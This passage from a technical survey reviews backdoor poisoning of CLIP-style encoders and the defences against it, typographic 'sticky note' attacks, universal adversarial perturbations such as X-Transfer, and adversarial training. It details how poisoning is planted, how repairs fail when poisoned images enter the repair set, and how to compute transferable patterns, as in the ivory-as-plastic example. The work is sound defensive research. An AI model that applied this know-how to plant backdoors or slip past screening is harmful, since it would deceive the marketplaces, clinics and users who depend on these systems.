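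When the method was also run on one clean CLIP model, the suspected class changed from run to run, first wool and then a desktop computer, and the reconstructed triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. One might therefore test for backdoors by repeating the search and checking whether it returns the same class with a working trigger. But one clean model is not enough to estimate the test's false-alarm rate.

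Sun and colleagues tried two attacks designed to resist trigger reconstruction. Under one of them, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of images, but the repair still cut the attack's success rate to 0.01%, so an imperfect copy of the trigger was evidently good enough. InverTune couldn't identify the target when the backdoor was very weak, with about 50 poisoned pairs in 500,000, but that attack worked on only 1.3% of images.

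### CleanCLIP: retraining each encoder on its own

Fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs often leaves a backdoor in place, because the pairs don't contain the trigger. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, add a second task that involves no pairs:

$$
L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{self}}
$$

$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual contrastive loss, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each task. $L_{\text{self}}$ is a contrastive loss that matches each image, and each text, with an altered copy of itself. To recognise a cropped or recoloured copy among other images, the image encoder has to use what the picture shows. This separates the embeddings of pictures with different content, while the backdoor depends on all triggered pictures having similar embeddings.

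Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. They had poisoned 1,500 of the pairs so that the models would classify images with the trigger as bananas. They then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 clean pairs. The middle columns give the share of triggered images that the model still classified as bananas.

| Fine-tuning task | Patch | Faint overlay | Warped image | Patch with truthful captions | ImageNet accuracy |
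|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18.3–19.3% |
| Matching pairs only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Matching altered copies only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1–19.0% |

The second task removes the backdoor, and the first preserves the match between images and text that zero-shot classification needs. The same combination is much less useful during the original training. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

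CleanCLIP's success varies with the attack and the data. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the patch trigger still worked on 53% of images, but the overlay trigger worked on 6%. When COCO captions replaced the clean pairs, the patch worked on 29% of images and the overlay on 0%. With SBU, another caption collection, the rates were 2.5% and 20%. Both replacements also lowered ImageNet accuracy from about 19% to 15%.

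In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50 and then repaired the model with 250,000 clean pairs. The share of triggered photos that fooled the model fell from 94.6% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

A developer who needs only a classifier can fine-tune the image encoder on labelled photos instead. With 50,000 ImageNet photos, this cut the success rates of all four attacks to 0.2% or less. However, the resulting model can classify only those labels, and some attackers design their backdoors to survive such training.

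In the same study, Bansal and colleagues poisoned only 75 of 3 million pairs, and the patch worked on 95.3% of images. Carlini and Terzis had needed 300 poisoned pairs to succeed about half the time. Bansal and colleagues also trained for 64 passes instead of 30, in batches of 128 instead of 1,024, so the training schedule may matter as much as the number of poisoned pairs.

### Choosing the data for the repair

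CleanCLIP treats all clean pairs alike. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) try to use fewer pairs by first finding which labels the backdoor affects. Their method, EftCLIP, compares the suspect model with a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model can't find one, something else in the picture may be acting as a trigger. EftCLIP then cuts out each region and runs it through CLIP again to narrow down the cause. It fills the fine-tuning set mainly with clean pictures of the affected labels, then fine-tunes as in CleanCLIP.

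In tests with 500 and 1,000 backdoored images, EftCLIP found the trigger in 87% to 90% of them. Those figures don't show how often it would flag a clean image. The comparison also requires a segmentation model that doesn't share the fault, and it should work best when the trigger occupies a region that can be cut out, unlike a pattern spread over the whole image.

### GARD: repairing without a target

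Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, try to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger or target. (They are not the group that trained SigLIP on 100 billion pairs.) For each clean image they compute two altered versions, one with a faint perturbation over the whole picture and one with a 32-pixel patch in the middle. Both move the embedding as far as possible from where it was, in any direction. Retraining then pulls the altered versions back:

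$$
L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,L_{\text{whole}}+0.8\,L_{\text{patch}},\qquad L_q=\operatorname{mean}_x\left[1-\cos\left(f(x^q),f(x)\right)\right]
$$

Here $x^q$ is one of the altered versions of image $x$, and training uses the embedding of the clean image, $f(x)$, as a fixed target. The method repeats both steps for ten passes over 20,000 labelled ImageNet photos.

The two kinds of alteration expose different backdoors. On a model with a BadVision backdoor, whose trigger covers the whole image, the faint whole-image perturbation raised the average probability of the attacker's class by 30.6 percentage points, while the patch raised it by 0.03. On a model with a BadCLIP backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch in one corner, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the perturbation raised it by 0.1. The alteration therefore doesn't have to match the trigger's size or position. When Wang and colleagues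 retrained without the patch, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.8% of the time. When they retrained without the whole-image perturbation, BadVision succeeded 36.6% of the time.

With both, the success rates of six attacks fell below 1% on the ViT-B/32 and the ResNet-50. Accuracy changed by between +0.4 and −2.5 points on the ViT-B/32 and fell by up to 6.2 points on the ResNet-50. These figures somewhat overstate GARD's performance, because it retrains on ImageNet photos and labels and is also tested on ImageNet. GARD lost between 2 and 8 points in a retrieval test, for which it used captions from the web.

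Reconstructing the trigger may be necessary only for a small repair. Sun and colleagues concluded that it is indispensable, which GARD's results appear to contradict. When they used their universal perturbation for the repair instead of a reconstructed trigger, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 54.3% of the time. But they retrained a few neurons for 200 steps, using one batch of 64 images and a single fixed pattern. GARD retrains on 20,000 images and computes new alterations for each one.

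The images for the repair have to be clean. Wang and colleagues added a few images with the attacker's trigger and label to the 20,000:

| Poisoned images in the repair set | BadCLIP's success rate after repair | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 60.5% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 60.6% |

An encoder's accuracy does not show whether it is poisoned. A developer might well repair the encoder with images from the same web collection that poisoned it. If 1,500 of the collection's 3 million pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about ten poisoned pairs.

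Wang and colleagues also tested GARD against attackers who know how it works. One attack simulated the repair on a copy of the model while planting the backdoor, and another tried to make the model less sensitive to GARD's alterations. GARD cut the success rate of both attacks to below 1%. The simulation covered only two steps of the repair at a time and relied on an approximation, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

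### Two groups test the same repairs

Sun et al. and Wang et al. both tested four repairs against the BadCLIP attack, with "mushroom" as the target. One of the repairs, PAR ("perturb and recover"), is another fine-tuning method. The table gives the attack's success rate after each repair.

| Repair | ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues | ViT-B/32, Wang and colleagues |
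|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Matching clean pairs | 86.0% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.2% | 20.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| PAR | 17.8% | 2.5% | 76.4% | 19.6% |
| InverTune | 0.5% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The two groups used the same number of clean pairs and nearly the same settings, yet their results for CleanCLIP on the ResNet-50 differ by 55 points. Each group planted its own backdoor, and small differences in the trigger or the training evidently have a large effect on the result. A single published success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a repair will work on an unknown backdoor.

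InverTune does best in its developers' own test and somewhat worse in the other. Wang and colleagues also found that it failed when they replaced BadCLIP's patch with a pattern over the whole image and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune incorrectly identified "screen" as the target, and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. When they gave it the correct target, the rate fell to 3.5%. The same weakness explains why BadVision still succeeded 55.7% of the time after InverTune's repair.

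All these repairs were tested on small encoders trained with CLIP's softmax loss. SigLIP 2's different training tasks may make a backdoor easier or harder to remove.

### Screening each image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs neither clean data nor access to the weights. It gradually covers an image and tracks how the embedding changes. While the trigger is visible, it dominates the encoder's output, so hiding other parts of the image hardly changes the embedding. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder responds to the rest of the image and the embedding changes abruptly. The embedding of a clean image changes gradually throughout.

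BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares and hides them one at a time, in random order, until three-quarters are hidden. It embeds each version of the image and uses the distances between the first five embeddings to estimate how much the embedding normally moves. It then clusters the embeddings, using a multiple of that distance to decide which belong together, and flags the image if they form more than one cluster.

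| Attack and model | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, small ResNet | 95.8% | 17.4% | 0.03 |
| Drupe, small ResNet | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.03 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 0.22 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 0.20 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.2 |

The times are for a single RTX 4090 graphics card. LLaVA takes 9.9 seconds to answer a question about an image, so the check adds about a third to that time. Against the same attack, two earlier detectors caught only 7% and 41% of triggered images, with slightly more false alarms.

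The false alarms limit how a system can use the flags. Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 listing photos, 100 of them with a trigger. At the rates for the ViT-B/32, BackdoorIDS flags 96 of the 100 and about 25,700 clean ones, so blocking every flagged photo would reject about a quarter of honest sellers' photos. Raising the clustering distance reduces false alarms but lets more photos with triggers through.

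An attacker who knows the method could try to build a backdoor that weakens gradually as parts of the trigger disappear, which would remove the jump. Of the attacks in the table, Drupe comes closest to this because it makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean images. BackdoorIDS caught a smaller share of Drupe's images than of any other attack's, but about half of the images it missed didn't fool the classifier. Heavy JPEG compression is a simpler obstacle, and at quality settings below 40, BackdoorIDS could no longer recognise BadCLIP's triggers on the ViT-B/32.

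The method also needs the embedding of every masked version, so a customer of a chat service that returns only text can't use it, though the company that runs the service can.

### The methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested each of the first four repairs below on the ViT-B/32 against the same six backdoors, and the figures for these repairs are ranges across those attacks. The accuracy figure for BackdoorIDS counts each flagged clean image as an error.

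| Method | What the user needs | Attacks tested | Attack success left | ImageNet accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Weights, some images | Three kinds, on 444 encoders | Detects only | None |
| CleanCLIP | Weights, 500,000 clean pairs | Six | 0.04–77.5% | 4.8–7.6 points |
| PAR | Weights, 500,000 clean pairs | Six | 0.07–43.2% | 5.3–11.3 points |
| InverTune | Weights, 50,000 clean images | Six | 0.5–55.7% | 1.5–4.3 points |
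| GARD | Weights, 20,000 labelled clean images | Six | 0.01–0.9% | Up to 2.5 points |
| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings of submitted images | Four, on five models | 3.0–7.6% | 13–19 points, on various tasks |

GARD has the best figures, but they come from the group that developed it. On one RTX 4090 it took 43 minutes, compared with 93 for InverTune, 148 for PAR and 215 for CleanCLIP.

### What a small team can do before adopting a checkpoint

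The easiest protection is to avoid files of unknown history. If a checkpoint is supposed to be a copy of a well-known encoder, a team can download the original from its maker and compare the hashes. A converted copy will have a different hash, but the team can compare the weights directly and should look for an explanation if they differ by more than rounding error.

If a stranger has fine-tuned an encoder, the team has no original to compare it with. They can run a trigger search such as DECREE on it and on several trusted encoders of the same architecture to estimate what pattern size is normal. If the search finds a much smaller pattern for the suspect encoder than for the others, they should choose another encoder. If it doesn't, they have ruled out only the kinds of backdoor the search can find.

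A team can repair an encoder even if tests haven't found a backdoor. InverTune lowered the accuracy of a clean CLIP model by less than a point, and a method like GARD takes less than an hour on a single graphics card. The repair images should come from a source unconnected with the encoder's publisher and its training data. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure damage to rare concepts or other languages, so the team should test the classes that matter in its product. It should also repair the encoder before training a classifier or a language model on it, because the repair changes the embeddings. If the team fine-tunes the encoder afterwards, it should search for backdoors again in the fine-tuned version, in case the training has activated a dormant one.

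Screening is most useful where a wrong answer could do serious harm and a person can look at the flagged images. If BackdoorIDS has a similar false-alarm rate on scans, it would flag about 50 of the 200 scans a clinic takes in a day, and staff could review those. At the same rate, a marketplace with 100,000 photos a day would have about 25,000 flagged, too many for people to check.

These methods look for triggers in images. CleanCLIP also retrains the text encoder, but Bansal and colleagues tested it only with image triggers. A team whose search tool takes queries from strangers can reduce the risk of text triggers by using the original model's text encoder, as the encoder swaps by Xiang and colleagues suggest. This works only if the fine-tuned image encoder still matches the original text encoder, which the team can check with a quick test of zero-shot accuracy.

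## Altered images that fool many systems at once

Someone can alter a picture to fool an encoder even if the encoder's history is fully documented and it has no backdoor. The simplest way is to add a handwritten word. Because many systems share a few public encoders, an alteration that fools one encoder may fool every system that uses it.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the photograph and reports that the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. According to Gizmodo Australia, CLIP was more confident in the label "iPod" than it had been in "apple".

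OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces the effect to units inside the network that respond to one idea in several forms. One responds to a photo of a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a picture of a poodle make CLIP see a piggy bank. OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and noted that they need only pen and paper. According to the credits of the full study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the team confirmed the attacks with linear probes as well as zero-shot classification. A developer therefore can't rely on a trained classifier to avoid them. The ivory seller could try placing a card reading "plastic" next to the carving.

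### Captions that teach a model to read

Contrastive training rewards a model for reading text in images. If a book's title appears both on the cover and in the caption, the model can match the image to the caption without recognising that the image shows a book. In about a third of LAION's English pairs, the image and caption share text in this way.

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on different selections of 3 million LAION pairs to separate the effect of text in images from the effect of captions that repeat it.

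| Training pairs | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in any image | 22.8% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| Text in every image, including at least 30% of the caption's words | 3.1% |
| Text in every image, including all of the caption's words | 1.2% |

Text in images does harm mainly when the caption repeats it, because the model can then lower its loss by reading alone. With 12 million pairs, leaving out all images with text raised accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9%. Doing this to the whole dataset would remove more than half of it, and the model would lose much of its ability to find a poster by its title or a product by its brand.

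### Handwritten notes and 99 encoders

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the weakness with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word. Nine people took the pictures with their own phones. Each encoder had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour and repeated the test.

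Across 99 CLIP-style encoders, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Typing the same words into the photos lowered it by 36 points, so a seller could edit the image file instead of using a real note. The table shows some of the handwriting results.

| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
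| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | DataComp's pool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Google | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder picked the answer on the note about two times out of three, where guessing would give 50%. Larger notes were more effective, and Vision Transformers that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more susceptible. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

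The test also adds to the evidence that filtering data with CLIP passes on CLIP's bias towards text. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered DataComp pool scored 88.7% with the writing visible, while one trained on the part of that pool selected with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 71.2%. This comparison is cleaner than those between LAION and other datasets because both models draw on the same pool. But filtered data also tends to produce a more capable model, so the lower score may instead reflect a better ability to recognise written words. Two models trained on the DataComp organisers' own selection scored 80.1% at the competition's second-largest scale and 68.4% at its largest, so more training on more data can also increase the weakness.

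### What assistants inherit

Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same photos to vision-language models and asked them to choose between the object and the written word. All the LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA on Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
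| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA gets 84.9% right, although its encoder alone gets only 33.9% right. The encoder's detailed features must therefore still show which object is in the picture, even when the short embedding lies closer to the written word. A stronger language model seems better at using these features. But size alone isn't enough, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

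In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a LLaVA-style model with an encoder that had done better on the notes, keeping the language model and training data the same. The resulting model was not clearly more resistant, and its overall performance fell. Choosing an encoder by its score on this test may therefore help a zero-shot classifier much more than an assistant.

The three closed commercial models lost between 3 and 15 points. Their makers don't disclose the encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether the resistance comes from the encoder or the language model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test is also mild, with a single question about an obvious object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots that use CLIP, describes a stronger attack, SceneTAP, in which a language model chooses wording and a position that suit the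 scene. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even when the text was physically in front of the camera.

### Switching off the parts that read

The weakness is fairly localized in the network. A Vision Transformer passes information between image patches through attention heads, which each control how much every patch contributes. In CLIP, a few heads in the later layers carry information about written words into the class token, whose final state becomes the embedding. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that finds these heads and suppresses them without retraining the model.

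Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find them in a different way. They add words to 1,280 ImageNet photos, so that they know which patches contain text, and pick many random directions in each head's output. For each direction they calculate

$$
\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=A_{ij}\,(V_j-F_i)
$$

where $V_j$ is how strongly patch $j$ points in that direction, $A_{ij}$ the share of attention that position $i$ gives to the patch, and $F_i$ the total that the head passes to position $i$. The left side measures how much $F_i$ would rise if the head's raw attention score for the patch, $s_{ij}$, went up slightly. It is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch points in that direction more strongly than the average. If the large values fall mainly on the patches with text, the head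 is probably one that reads. In those heads, the method then makes the class token attend only to itself, so nothing from the patches gets through. Finding the heads takes less than a minute on one A100 processor.

Liu and colleagues tested five encoders trained on LAION's 2 billion English image-text pairs, using RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos with misleading written labels. Without a defence, the encoders identified the correct object in 50% to 61% of photos and chose the written word instead in 31% to 46%. Their defence raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for Dyslexify and 63.6% for an older defence that adds a trained word to the class descriptions. It lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

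The benefit almost disappears in vision-language models. On questions about images with misleading text, Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter version improved from 70.1% to 71.7% and a Gemma 3 model from 48.2% to 49.8%, while the larger of two InternVL3.5 models did not improve. One reason may be that these models take in the features of every patch, so text can reach the language model through many of them. An assistant also needs text to reach the language model this way when it has to read receipts and road signs.

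### Perturbations aimed at the embedding

A note in the picture is easy for a person to see, unlike a faint adversarial perturbation. The usual attack on a classifier looks for a small change that makes the correct label less likely, which requires knowing the classifier's labels. An attack on an encoder can do without them by pushing the altered image's embedding away from the original's:

$$
\min_{\delta}\ \operatorname{mean}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\left(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x)\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon
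$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ ranges over ordinary images, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the image encoders the attacker uses to compute the pattern. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to every colour value of every pixel. With one image and one encoder, the formula describes the basic attack. Averaging over many images gives a universal pattern, and averaging over several encoders makes the pattern more likely to work on other encoders. To aim for a particular mistake, the attacker instead maximises the cosine similarity between $f_i(x+\delta)$ and the embedding of a chosen sentence, such as "a plastic figurine".

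The formula contains no class list, search query or language model. A system built on a frozen encoder gets information about a picture only from the encoder's output. If an attacker alters a picture of an ivory carving so that its embedding is identical to that of a plastic figurine, every system that uses only this embedding must treat the two pictures alike. In practice the match is imperfect, so some systems will still give the right answer. A vision-language model may also distinguish the two pictures because it uses more than the short embedding.

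An attacker therefore needs only a downloaded copy of the encoder to compute the pattern. If the product uses a fine-tuned or different encoder, the attack works only if the pattern also fools that encoder.

### X-Transfer: one pattern for many encoders

X-Transfer, by Huang and colleagues, tests how widely a single pattern works across encoders. They computed the pattern on pools of public CLIP-style encoders, changing each colour value by at most 12/255, and then tried it on nine encoders outside the pools, including five from OpenAI and one SigLIP model.

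Using 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the method uses 16 at a time and favours those that the pattern has fooled least so far. Favouring these encoders contributes less than the size of the pool does. In a test with 16 encoders, choosing at random lowered the result from 69.2% to 66.9%.

| Encoders in the attacker's pool | Average loss of zero-shot performance on the nine others |
|---|---|
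| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The best earlier universal pattern caused a loss of 51.6%. Huang and colleagues call their measure the attack success rate, but it isn't the share of images that the encoder misreads. They define it as

$$
\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}
$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on ordinary images and $s_{\text{adv}}$ the score on the same images with the pattern. An encoder that drops from 80% accuracy to 20% has lost 75% of its performance, and so has one that drops from 40% to 10%. The first then misreads 80% of the images and the second 90%, many of which it would have misread anyway.

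The loss also varied widely between the eight test sets. With the pool of 64, it was 57.1% on STL-10, a set of photos in ten broad classes, 63.4% on ImageNet, and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures. The loss of 87.6% on CIFAR-10 is close to the maximum, because an encoder that guesses among ten classes still gets a tenth of the images right.

To people, the patterns look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. With the pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures as ships and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures as rays. When classifying types of places, it labeled 31% of images "cheese factory". The pattern evidently adds content that overrides the original picture.

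Vision-language models lost less on average, and the effect varied widely. The table shows the relative loss with the pool of 64.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30K | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
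| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Sharing an encoder exposes two systems to the same attack but does not make them equally vulnerable. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 have the same type of encoder, yet adding an adversarial pattern to the images reduced MiniGPT-4's performance by 4% and BLIP-2's by 67% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users. The two systems use different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways. MiniGPT-4 also takes larger images, so the pattern was stretched to fit, which may have weakened it.

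The goal of the targeted version was to make the encoders match each altered image to one of ten chosen sentences. The success rate in this test is the actual share of images, and it averaged 80.4% across the nine encoders. It was 57.2% on ImageNet, where the sentence competes with 1,000 classes. In a search of 3,900 COCO images for the chosen sentence, the altered picture ranked 168th on average. That is much higher than an unrelated picture would normally rank, but few users would scroll that far. The vision-language models' captions also shared only some of their wording with the target sentence.

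### Why changing the encoder gives limited protection

Replacing OpenAI's CLIP with another group's encoder gives a developer some protection from these attacks if the attacker has only one encoder, especially an old one, since patterns computed on ResNets carried over poorly to Vision Transformers. It helps much less against an attacker who has a varied set of encoders, which anyone can download.

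Four of the nine encoders in the test had close relatives in the pool of 64, so they were less independent than the word "unseen" suggests. The MetaCLIP victim, for example, had a smaller sibling there trained on the same data, and the SigLIP victim had a larger one. The other five, all from OpenAI, are a better test because the pool contained none of OpenAI's weights and the company hasn't released its training data. Huang and colleagues report that X-Transfer outperformed the earlier patterns on all nine, including these five.

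Separately trained encoders probably share weaknesses because they learn similar associations from similar web pages. Huang and colleagues computed a pattern on encoders fine-tuned with satellite images, and it looked like satellite images. When they kept the same encoders but replaced the ImageNet photos with COCO photos, the average loss changed only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The pattern therefore depends mostly on what the encoders have learned.

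Changing the encoder helps more against written words than against faint patterns. In the two-label test, switching a zero-shot classifier from OpenAI's 336-pixel model to SigLIP would raise its score from 34% to 81%. Developers who make this switch still need to defend against faint patterns.

X-Transfer's tests cover only open models. The commercial models' results with sticky notes are weak evidence of how those models would handle faint patterns, because a language model may recognise a note as a note, whereas a pattern changes the features the model relies on to recognise anything. Keeping the encoder secret makes an attack harder, but X-Transfer was designed for attackers who don't know the encoder.

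### Training an encoder to resist

Adversarial training, the main defence, puts altered images into the training itself. At each step, the developer computes the most damaging small change to each image and then adjusts the weights so that the encoder withstands it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP on labelled ImageNet photos:

$$
\min_{f'}\ \operatorname{mean}_{(x,c)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_{f'}(c\mid x')\right]
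$$

The inner part finds the altered image $x'$ that makes the correct class $c$ least likely in zero-shot classification. The outer part changes the encoder $f'$ to make that class likely again. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels:

$$
\min_{f'}\ \operatorname{mean}_{x}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|f'(x')-f(x)\right\|^2\right]
$$

Here $f$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and $f'$ starts as a copy of it. Training moves the $f'$ embedding of every altered image toward the $f$ embedding of the clean version. This is the reverse of the embedding attack, and it also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals.

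That matters for vision-language models, whose projector and language model were trained on the old features. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) describes FARE as a plug-and-play replacement that makes such models more robust. The usual test replaces only the encoder in a model such as LLaVA.

Huang and colleagues tried their attack on versions of both encoders trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255. They used the faint pattern, a pattern with a penalty on its total size instead of a limit per pixel, and a visible patch. The table gives the average relative loss of zero-shot performance.

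| Alteration | Nine ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, limited per pixel | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Pattern with a penalty on total size | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Training protects strongly against the kind of change it used, even though the test pattern was six times larger than the changes used in training. It protects much less against the second kind and not at all against the patch. There is also no reason to expect it to protect against a handwritten note, which changes some pixels by far more than 2/255.

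The patch result needs some caution because Huang and colleagues set no fixed limit on the patch's size. They only penalised large patches, and they relaxed the penalty as the attacker's pool grew. The loss on ordinary encoders was 50% with a pool of 16, 56% with 32 and 96% with 64, and the last jump may come partly from a bigger patch. The top row may make the defence look better than it is, because the pattern came from ordinary encoders. An attacker who downloads FARE could compute a pattern on FARE itself, separately for each image.

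An encoder that loses only a small fraction of its accuracy on altered images may also have had low accuracy to begin with. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet causes large drops in CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering under natural variation, and robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. A marketplace that adopted such an encoder would resist a few dishonest sellers but make more mistakes on honest sellers' unusual photos.

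This drawback seems to come partly from fine-tuning on too narrow a dataset. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) criticises existing methods for making too little use of language. *Double Visual Defense* trains a model called ΔCLIP adversarially from the start, on web-scale image-text pairs. For each batch, the method alters the images so that the model matches them with the wrong captions, then trains the model to match them with the right ones. The paper reports much better robustness, with CLIP's zero-shot ability largely intact.

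*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the scale of adversarial training matters. It compares encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone with the AdvXL encoders, which were first trained this way on web-scale image-text pairs. A linear layer maps each encoder's features to CLIP's so they work with CLIP's class descriptions. The AdvXL encoders keep strong zero-shot performance on a range of tests, while the ImageNet-only encoders transfer poorly and are noticeably less robust in multimodal tasks.

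If finding the most damaging change to an image takes ten rounds of backpropagation, each step of adversarial training requires about eleven times the usual computation. Few groups have the computing power to do that for billions of image-text pairs, so the public is likely to get only a few robust encoders, which many systems would then share.

All these methods protect the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial fine-tuning to the text encoder, because small changes to a prompt or query can also shift its embedding. The paper's method, LEAF, improved search results and generated images when the text contained such changes. It also preserved the performance of robust image encoders, so a developer can combine one with a LEAF text encoder.
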